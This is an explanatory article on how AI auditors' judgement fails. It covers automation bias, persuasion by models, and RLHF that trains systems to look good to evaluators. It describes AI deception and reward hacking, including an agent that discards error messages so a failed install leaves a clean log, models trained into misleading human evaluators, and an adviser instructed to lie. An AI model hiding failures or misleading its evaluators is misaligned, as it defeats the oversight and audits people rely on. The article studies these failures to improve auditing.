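# Auditing AI systems when the auditor may be biased or deceived

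## What an audit is and how an auditor's judgement can fail

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system's code or behaviour that produces a finding other people will rely on. Developers, governments and independent research groups carry out audits to learn, for example, whether AI-written code contains a security hole, whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions to people who ask for them, or whether a company's published safety claims are true. Software does much of the routine work, but a person usually decides whether the results are good enough, and that person's judgement can fail in ways that better software does not fix.

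Many of the AI systems that auditors examine are language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, write code and operate other software. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour with further training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This complicates an auditor's work because RLHF favours outputs that look good to human raters, and those outputs are usually but not always good. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. This complicates an audit too, because the chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer but may not be accurate.

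### From claim to verdict

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent checks on the companies that build the most capable models. It describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give others grounds to trust those claims. An audit involves both verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses a system's properties, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them.

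An audit can be seen as a chain. Someone makes a claim, such as that a piece of code is safe to run or that a model refuses to help with weapons. Someone gathers evidence about the code or the model's behaviour. A person interprets the evidence and gives a verdict, and other people, most of whom never see the evidence, act on it. Accountants use the same structure. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of an international standard for assurance work other than the auditing of past accounts, a "responsible party" answers for the subject matter, a "practitioner" obtains evidence and reaches a conclusion, and "intended users" rely on it. The standard defines "engagement risk" as the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong, which covers a wrongful pass but not a wrongful fail.

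In August 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its systems. It also let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, analyse internal data covering about 11 weeks and interview employees. METR's researchers read the public report alongside a private version and other non-public data. They concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much the company's AI development was speeding up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This finding mattered to investors because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, but they had little means of checking it because Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. One of Anthropic's co-founders acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

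Outside auditors can now get a good deal of evidence, but they still have to interpret it. In 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these give the assessors access to evidence including model checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different points in its training), source code, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three preconditions for monitoring an AI system: the overseer has to have the right information, notice the relevant parts of it, and interpret them correctly. Access agreements supply information and good tools help people notice what is relevant. Interpretation, according to the paper, depends on the overseer's prior beliefs, experience and biases, and on how bad she thinks the consequences of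 a mistake or an intervention would be.

### Four ways to misread the evidence

Some auditors fail because they don't know the programming language well enough or have too little time. They can often tell that they missed something, and can report, for example, that they never reviewed the login code. Compromised judgement is a different kind of failure, in which bias, deception, persuasion or a stake in the result pushes an auditor's judgement away from the evidence, whether or not they notice.

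A lean towards a pass does not reliably distinguish compromised auditors from unskilled ones. An auditor who cannot read the code will find nothing wrong with it, and finding nothing usually counts as a pass. A better test is to ask whether giving the same person another week and a training course would fix the problem. If so, the problem was skill or time.

A reviewer who has approved 39 pieces of code from the same AI assistant, all of them fine, may miss a bug in the fortieth that she would have found in code from a contractor she had never met. This is deference by habit. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, in which people assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that being an auditor may even encourage this bias, since a highly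 trained judge may assume that a system must be very competent if someone is paying her to evaluate it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

An auditor can also reason well from misleading evidence. A developer might hand over only the favourable test results. A model might behave well because the situation looks like a test. RLHF might have made a model's wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. In all these cases, more time on the same material may only make the auditor surer of the wrong conclusion, so she needs different evidence. Brundage and colleagues account for this problem in a scale of four assurance levels, the upper two of which they judge not yet feasible. At the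 lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the top level can they rule out significant deception by the company. Current practice does not go beyond the lowest level.

Discussing a concern with the model creates a separate danger. Suppose the auditor asks the model about a suspicious line of code. The model gives a fluent explanation and answers her objections, and after three rounds she drops the concern. She changed her mind because of arguments fitted to her particular doubts, not because of any change in the code. Extra time can hurt here because it allows more rounds. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and human or AI judges became less accurate as the adviser became more capable.

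The last kind of failure comes from the auditor's own interest in the result, and it can happen whatever the AI system does. She may want the system to pass because her employer has announced a launch date, or because the client decides who gets next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow the scope of a check or sign off early. Even METR, which accepts no payment for its assessments, depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models. An auditor with such an interest may stop one test sooner than she otherwise would, even if she never lies. Skill doesn't prevent this, and a skilled auditor is also better at constructing a respectable case for the result she wants.

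In practice, these failures mix. An auditor who wants a pass is presumably easier to persuade, and one who defers by habit won't look for evidence that the developer left out. The accounting profession treats most of these as failures of objectivity. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), defines objectivity as exercising judgement without letting bias, conflict of interest, or undue influence or reliance compromise it.

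### More lenient, but no less able

To measure any of this, it helps to treat the auditor as a detector. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, take this approach to people who oversee AI, using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Two numbers describe the auditor's results:

- The detection rate is the share of real faults that the auditor flags.
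- The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the auditor wrongly flags as faulty.

These numbers depend on both the auditor's ability to tell faulty systems from sound ones and her decision threshold. Suppose each system she examines leaves her with some amount of suspicion. Faulty systems leave more on average, but the two groups overlap because some sound systems look odd and some faulty ones look clean. Her ability is the distance between the two groups, and her threshold is the amount of suspicion she needs before she flags a system. If she raises the threshold, she becomes more lenient and flags fewer systems of both kinds, so her detection rate and false alarm rate both fall even though her ability hasn't changed.

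There is a simple way to calculate both quantities, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give as

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and Z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. The quantity d′ is ability and c is the threshold. An auditor who detects 70% of faults with a 10% false alarm rate has a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.4. Now keep d′ where it is and raise c to about 1.7. The detection rate drops to 20% and the false alarm rate to about 0.4%. This auditor sees the difference between good and bad exactly as well as before, and misses four faults in five.

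Thresholds do shift by themselves like this. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, and researchers vary how often it is there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one (a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large), while their ability to recognise targets barely differed (0.13, not statistically distinguishable from zero). An auditor who has rarely seen serious faults may well come to need more evidence before reporting one, too. There are two reasons to expect a smaller shift in auditors, though. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and the shift was bigger when people learned after every trial whether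 they had been right, which auditors seldom do.

Advice from an AI can move the threshold too. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some of the participants saw simulated AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. They accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked alone, but their overall accuracy and d′ were not significantly different. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. The participants were lay people doing word puzzles, so the effect may differ in size for professional auditors.

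The threshold can also move towards suspicion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which came with a long account of how carefully another AI had verified them. Across the five models, detection of faults stayed above 99%, though this may not hold for hidden faults, since the evidence of each fault was always on display. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of sound recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%. Chen and colleagues note that a single accuracy score cannot show whether an auditor has become more discerning or only more suspicious.

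### What a pass is worth

People who rely on an audit mostly want to know how likely a system that passed is to have a serious fault anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 out of 1,000 systems have a serious fault and the other 900 are sound. An auditor with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate passes 30 of the faulty systems and 810 of the sound ones. Of the 840 systems that pass, 30 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10% to about 3.6%.

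Suppose that deference cuts her detection rate to 20% while her false alarm rate stays at 10%. She still raises many objections, but most of them are to sound systems. She passes 80 faulty systems and 810 sound ones, so a system that passes has about a 9% chance of being faulty. Anyone who relies on a pass has learned almost nothing from it, and may be worse off than with no audit if it makes them less careful.

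The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds of a fault after a pass = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and the pass carries no information. This is true both for an auditor who flags half of everything at random and for one who approves everything without opening the file. The table also includes the lenient auditor whose ability is unchanged, and shows how each auditor would score on plain accuracy.

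| Auditor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a fault after a pass | Share of verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 10% | 3.6% | 88% |
| Defers to the system | 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 83% |
| Equally able, but lenient | 20% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 92% |
| Flags one in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The last column gives a perverse ranking because, when faults are rare, approving everything yields more correct verdicts than careful work does, and the lenient auditor scores highest of all. Clients would probably favour her too, because they follow up flags, and about 85% of the systems she flags are faulty, against 44% for the careful auditor. They don't see the 80 faulty systems she passed until something goes wrong.

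A pass looks the same whichever of these auditors issued it. Over a long series of audits their pass rates would differ (84% for the careful auditor, 89% for the one who defers), but a gap of that size takes many audits to establish, and it could also mean that one auditor happened to see better systems. Measuring the detection rate itself requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each item, established independently of the auditor and the system. Obtaining this takes a lot of resources. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes regulators as choosing between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests of human overseers, which are resource-intensive. Asking the auditor is easier still, but she may sincerely believe that she weighed everything on its merits even if she did not. IFAC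 warns accountants that people often fail to see their own biases.

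## How auditors come to defer to the system they are checking

An auditor can come to rely on the system she is checking without deciding to. She expects it to be competent, perhaps because it has been right before, and she sees its answer before working out her own. She then looks into that answer, finds some evidence that fits it, and becomes more confident than the evidence justifies.

Three biases known to psychologists lie behind these steps. Automation bias, the tendency to believe machines too readily, leads the auditor to expect the system to be competent. Once she has seen the system's answer, anchoring keeps her close to it, because people tend to adjust too little from someone else's figure or verdict. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, affects what she searches for, how she interprets it and what she remembers.

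Suppose a model screens a chatbot's logs for dangerous instructions. It reports finding none and cites five conversations in which the chatbot refused to help. The auditor looks up all five and finds that the model described them accurately. She becomes more confident in the report, although five refusals are hardly evidence about the thousands of conversations the model did not cite.

A system may sway an auditor even without giving its answer. Recchia and colleagues warn of an "implicit consultancy effect", in which an evaluator knows or can guess what the model would claim, and this shapes her beliefs before she starts checking. For example, an auditor deciding whether a powerful model is honest about its aims knows in advance that it will claim to be. If it has been right about most other things, she is already inclined to believe it.

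### Questioning the model about its answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies with people who knew that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first, they gave 192 people recruited online four hard two-choice questions each, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first gave their own answer as a probability, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations behind today's, in open conversation and without access to the web. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. They also taught all participants some ways to cross-examine it, such as asking about single facts and restarting the conversation to see whether the answer changed.

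Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversations, slightly better than guessing, and 71% of the time afterwards. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so anyone who had copied them without asking questions would have done better than the average participant. The probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81, so they also trusted it somewhat more than its accuracy justified.

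The participants' detection and false-rejection rates can be calculated from the published counts. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, which is a detection rate of 37.5%. Participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. At those rates, an answer had a 25% chance of being wrong before review and about a 20% chance after a participant accepted it, which is a small improvement for seven minutes of questioning per item.

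Before questioning the model, half of the participants read two arguments that it had written, one for each answer. This is close to a single round of debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. These participants moved less towards the model's preferred answer, multiplying the odds they gave that answer by about 3 on average, against about 5 for the others. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that the planned tests did not distinguish from chance.

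The arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions it had got right. This may be the most useful result in the study, because an audit exists to catch wrong answers. But it comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not committed to in advance, and it needs repeating. The second study did not test it because it used a different kind of help.

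Half of the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, but this made no detectable difference. The bonus depended on whether another AI became more accurate by imitating their questioning, so it was a rather indirect reward for getting an answer right.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

Spending seven minutes with a chatbot and no other sources is not much like auditing. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers whom they had tested on a shorter version of the task. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, gave a second probability, searched the web for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4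 had written to help them check its answer.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people on average became more confident in its answer after 20 minutes of independent research, even though the research should have made them less confident. This also happened in a second wave of the study, in which the researchers paid $15 for every correct answer.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this might happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, but GPT-4 translated the whole sentence in its explanation. A freelancer who looked up the opening words and found that they did mean "At the funeral, I" had confirmed part of the explanation but learned nothing about which option was correct, because both began with those words. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the final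 answer whenever they found support for any of the claims around it.

The study cannot prove that this is what happened. Some questions may have been hard because the material online was misleading, in which case an unbiased person would also have become more confident in the wrong answer. The instructions may have contributed too. In the first wave, freelancers who finished early had to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer, which tends to turn up minor points that support it. But confidence in wrong answers also rose in the second wave, which did not have this rule.

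GPT-4's list of research questions did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. In the first wave, the group with the list did slightly but significantly worse. One reason may be that the questions were poor, since experts judged only about 40% of them likely to be useful to a non-expert.

An extra group of ten people used only web search and never saw an AI answer. They also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Because the group had only ten people and the researchers did not assign them at random, this is only a hint that seeing the system's answer first may add little for someone who will do the research anyway.

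### Why an earlier experiment looked more hopeful

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They thought careful cross-examination was part of the reason. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that on factual questions, conversations ending in a correct answer were shorter than those ending in a wrong one, with an average of 4.5 messages from the participant against 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the gap was wider, at 3.6 against 5.8.

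Longer conversations did not end in better answers, which suggests that cross-examination was not exposing the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues propose that participants instead answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This strategy can make the person and the model more accurate together than either is alone, even if the person never catches the model in a mistake. It helps only while the person knows things that the model does not, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

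This reading is plausible but uncertain. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong simply because they are hard. The pattern was also absent from the other half of the experiment, in which people answered questions about a long text.

### Feedback and a system's track record

An auditor could adjust her trust in a system if she learned which of her past approvals were mistaken. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of feedback matters. In each of their four experiments, participants began with two-choice puzzles about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. In one puzzle, they had to decide whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. Participants got about half of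 the puzzles right.

Each participant then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser and could change her answer after each conversation. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer and to lie if that helped. The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations. A helpful adviser argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed one half the time, and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether she switched.

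In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the last round, 95% of those with a helpful assistant switched to its answer, compared with 61% of those with an unhelpful one. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who received no feedback. This time, 90% of those with a helpful assistant switched to its answer, and so did 89% of those with an unhelpful one, even though it had given four wrong answers in a row.

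The students were unsure about those last puzzles, so they had little reason not to switch. Experiment 3, with 420 students, made persuasion much harder. The last puzzle was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned feedback at random, so that the groups would not differ in other ways. With feedback, 67% of students accepted the wrong answer from a helpful assistant and 21% accepted it from an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

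| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Last puzzle | Switched after a helpful record | After a mixed record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | Participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | Participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | Participant confident and right | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | Participant confident and right | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
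| 4, AI | Yes | Participant confident, right half the time | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | Participant confident, right half the time | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. The AI was now GPT-5, the participants were American adults recruited online, and everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65%. They agreed with the AI more when it had a good track record, but a human adviser's track record made no significant difference.

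These results don't necessarily show that people trust machines more than other people. Nobody told the participants which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human ones and contained far more mathematics. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't understand the puzzle. Even when they had the correct answer to defend, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

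Participants trusted the AI from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to gain trust as a helpful assistant proved itself. In Experiment 4, 83% of the disagreements in the first conversation ended in the AI's favor, when it had no record yet. People lowered their trust when feedback exposed errors, but without feedback their reliance barely changed.

Participants noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, students followed the helpful and unhelpful assistants equally, but in a survey afterwards they rated the unhelpful one as wrong more often. In Experiment 1, participants received feedback but still took the unhelpful assistant's advice 61% of the time in the last round, then rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. An auditor who says she is sceptical of a system may therefore still have deferred to it. Participants also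 rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for the assistant's wrong advice, although it was following instructions to lie.

These percentages may not apply directly to auditors, for several reasons. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth had no group without feedback, so the finding that feedback is necessary comes only from students. Participants earned nothing for being right. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and most lasted a minute or two. The puzzles had two possible answers, many of them counterintuitive, whereas an auditor usually works in her own field and can run tests. But automation bias affects experts too, and an auditor's feedback is probably closer to Experiment 2 than to Experiment 1. If she approves a faulty system, she may hear about it months later or never,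 and by then other people's decisions may have contributed to the failure.

### What people do catch

Participants in these experiments had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but not enough to stop them moving towards the wrong ones. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 units of log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started with 50% confidence in the model's answer would end at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

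The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the correct answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model had changed its answer and argued for the correct one, so the participant had no error to find. Another 12 involved luck, a slip, prior knowledge or outside help. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them under questioning, or both. Cross-examination therefore worked in about one in five of the cases where the model had been wrong.

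This method depends on the model being inconsistent, and newer models may be more consistent. Jones and colleagues counted how often the AI gave up its assigned position during a conversation. GPT-4.5 did this in about 5% of the conversations where it defended a false answer, counting only puzzles used in all the experiments. GPT-5 never did it in 702 conversations. A model that sincerely holds a consistent set of mistaken beliefs would be equally hard to catch this way.

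Knowledge protected people to some extent. When participants started out 50% confident, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. At 90% confidence, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confidently right became harder to move. But people often misjudge what they know, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the AI's arguments about it. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly better.

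### Why sensible deference ruins an audit

Most people who use an AI system want the right answer, so if the system is usually right, it makes sense for them to accept its answers. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that when an AI was better than people at a task, people working with the AI usually did worse than the AI alone. In their own first study, participants who had not read arguments for both answers deferred more, which made their probability estimates more accurate overall.

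An auditor's job is to find the system's mistakes, but wanting her own answers to be right can lead her to defer to it. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. An auditor working alone would get 80% right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. She will disagree with the system on 40 of its 50 wrong answers and 190 of its 950 right ones, so when they disagree, she is wrong about 83% of the time. If she only wants to be right, she should defer every time, which would raise her accuracy from 80% to 95%.

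If she defers to the system every time, she approves all 50 errors and the audit is worthless. If she instead reports all 230 disagreements and someone settles them by other means, such as running a test or asking a specialist, that person will find 40 of the 50 errors, leaving 10 among the 770 answers she passed. Her judgement is worse than the system's but still very useful, as long as she does not adjust it to match.

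So an auditor should often flag an item that she believes is probably fine. This is awkward to ask, and it gets harder as systems improve. If the system in the example were right 99% of the time, only about 4% of her objections would be correct. After a few weeks in which nearly all her objections turn out to be mistaken, she might reasonably decide to raise fewer, much as people who search for rare targets come to demand more evidence before they report one.

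Feedback does not solve this problem and can make it worse. In Experiment 3, students who had seen the assistant give four right answers, each confirmed by feedback, abandoned a correct answer 67% of the time, more than any other group. The rate was 38% for students whose assistant had been equally accurate but who had received no feedback. The first group had correctly learned that the assistant had been reliable, and this misled them the one time it was wrong. An auditor of a very reliable system is in much the same position, since nearly all the feedback she gets will give her reason to trust it.

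Working conditions can also lead auditors to defer. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on AI systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. People who had come to rely on the direct-answer systems were then worse at noticing even obvious mistakes. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Spatola also argues that in offices with tight deadlines and productivity targets, deferring becomes the rational choice for the individual reviewer. Questioning an output takes time that a manager can measure, and the output is usually fine.

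## How a system's output can mislead or persuade its auditor

An auditor can defer to a system even when nothing in its output encourages her to. Developers also train many systems on human approval, which can shape the output in ways that make her mistakes more likely. If people rating a chatbot's answers prefer those with citations, training favours answers that look sourced, whether or not the sources exist. Someone has to look up the citations to tell whether they are real, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes this check as the expensive step that developers skip when they collect ratings.

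Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. RLHF usually involves two stand-ins. The first is people's ratings, which stand in for whether an output is correct. The second is a reward model, which developers train to predict the ratings because ratings are slow to collect. The system then learns from those predictions. If raters tend to make a certain mistake, the reward model learns it too, and training makes the system produce more of the kind of output that causes it.

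### Training on what the evaluator believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a system learns from RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. This is common with AI agents, which run commands and browse the web out of the user's sight.

Call everything that happens in one run s, and its true worth to the evaluator G(s). She sees only O(s), for example a log file. From the log she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run s′ that could have produced it. She then rates the run at its average worth under that belief:

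G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′

A system's policy, π, is how it chooses actions. The evaluator wants a policy with a high J, the average of G(s) over the runs that π produces. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF, even with unlimited ratings, instead favours a policy whose runs look good to her, meaning one with a high J_obs, the average of G_obs(s) over those runs.

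J and J_obs come apart because of the evaluator's errors. Her overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which she rates a run above its true worth, and her underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which she rates it below. Averaged over a policy's runs, these give

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Now suppose that the policy with the highest J_obs is not the truly best one. Compared with the best policy, it looks better and is worth less, so the left side of the equation is larger. The right side can be larger only if E⁺ has gone up, E⁻ has gone down, or both. Lang and colleagues name the two possibilities:

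- **Deceptive inflation** means that, compared with the best policy, the evaluator overestimates the system more (higher E⁺) and the system looks better to her (higher J_obs).
- **Overjustification** means that she underestimates the system less (lower E⁻) but its true worth has fallen (lower J). The system gives up something she values in order to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

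If the same events always leave the same log, RLHF must therefore produce at least one of these whenever it picks the wrong policy.

### A failed installation with a clean log

In one of their examples, an agent sets up software on a user's computer. It has earned 1 point for installing the drivers for a graphics card, and could go on to install CUDA, a toolkit that lets programs use the card for calculations. It can stop, try the installation with errors logged, or try it with error messages discarded. A successful installation earns another 10 points. A failed one loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hid the failure. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

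Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks the two explanations for a silent log are equally likely. If the policy logs errors, successes are worth 11 points and failures −4, for an average of 3.5, and she rates both correctly. If it hides errors, failures are worth −5, so the average is only 3. But when the installation fails, she sees a silent log and rates it −2, halfway between 1 and −5. The policy that hides errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5, and RLHF selects it, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

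The evaluator is already skeptical and assumes a 50% chance that a failure is being hidden when none is reported. But hiding errors remains advantageous unless she puts that chance above five in six.

More suspicion can also backfire. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop, which is worth 1 point, but stopping leaves a silent log, which she rates at −4.4. RLHF now favours attempting the installation with errors logged, which is called overjustification, because she rates a visible failure less harshly than a silent log.

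| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True worth, 50% success | Apparent worth, 50% suspicion | True worth, 10% success | Apparent worth, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

"Deceptive" here means only that training a system to look good systematically gives its evaluator false beliefs, whatever the system wants. The mathematics assumes that the evaluator averages over every possible explanation of a log. No real person does this, but Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people. Their experiments used simulated evaluators and very small tasks.

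In three of four simulated cases, telling the learning algorithm what the evaluator could see and what she believed led to the best policy where ordinary RLHF had not. It failed for the agent with even odds of success, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. The algorithm therefore cannot learn from the evaluator's choices how differently she values the two.

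An auditor who reads the same logs as the raters sees output that training has made look good to them. She would do better to check whether CUDA is installed on the computer. Lang and colleagues note that an ideally rational evaluator who knew the system's policy in advance could rate it correctly without seeing any logs, but the purpose of an audit is to find out how the system behaves.

### An experiment with human evaluators

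*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people miss more errors in a model's output after RLHF than before. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answer. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a hard coding problem.

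The evaluators for the first task were 35 freelancers with experience of reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to read the passage and judge each answer. The evaluators for the second task were ten students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

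For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Passing these tests correlated more strongly with human approval than correctness did (0.59 against 0.49).

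| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before | All judgements that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

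The main result is that people accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24.1 percentage points on questions and 18.3 points on programs. The paper calls this a rise in the false positive rate because it treats approval as a positive result. For an auditor, whose job is to find faults, it is a rise in missed faults. The share of wrong outputs that people caught fell from 59% to 35% on questions and from 70% to 52% on programs. The models' outputs were hardly more likely to be correct than before.

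The published figures also suggest that evaluators became worse at judging correctness, not just more lenient. For programs, the approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and the error rate by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed about the same, evaluators must have rejected correct programs about as often as before. Evaluators who had only become more lenient would have rejected fewer of them.

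The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard after RLHF. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program the model wrote after RLHF, compared with 540 seconds on each one it wrote before, and they wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF in each of the three setups, so the result wasn't due to a few careless people.

### The failed replication

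In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and found what they consider major bugs. During training on the question task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified at least 86% as lacking enough information to settle the question, so the model being trained could rarely learn to answer correctly.

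The reward model received even less information. It was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether the argument was true and could reward little except how convincing it sounded. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model trained under these conditions has almost nothing to learn except how to sound convincing. They think the experiment should be classed as one that pushed the model towards misleading people, whereas Wen and colleagues had presented it as a study of standard training.

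They then reran one of the three setups, the question task with the general reward model. With the original code, the model's reward again rose during training while its accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave both models the full passage, replaced the underlying model, Llama 2, with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of falling.

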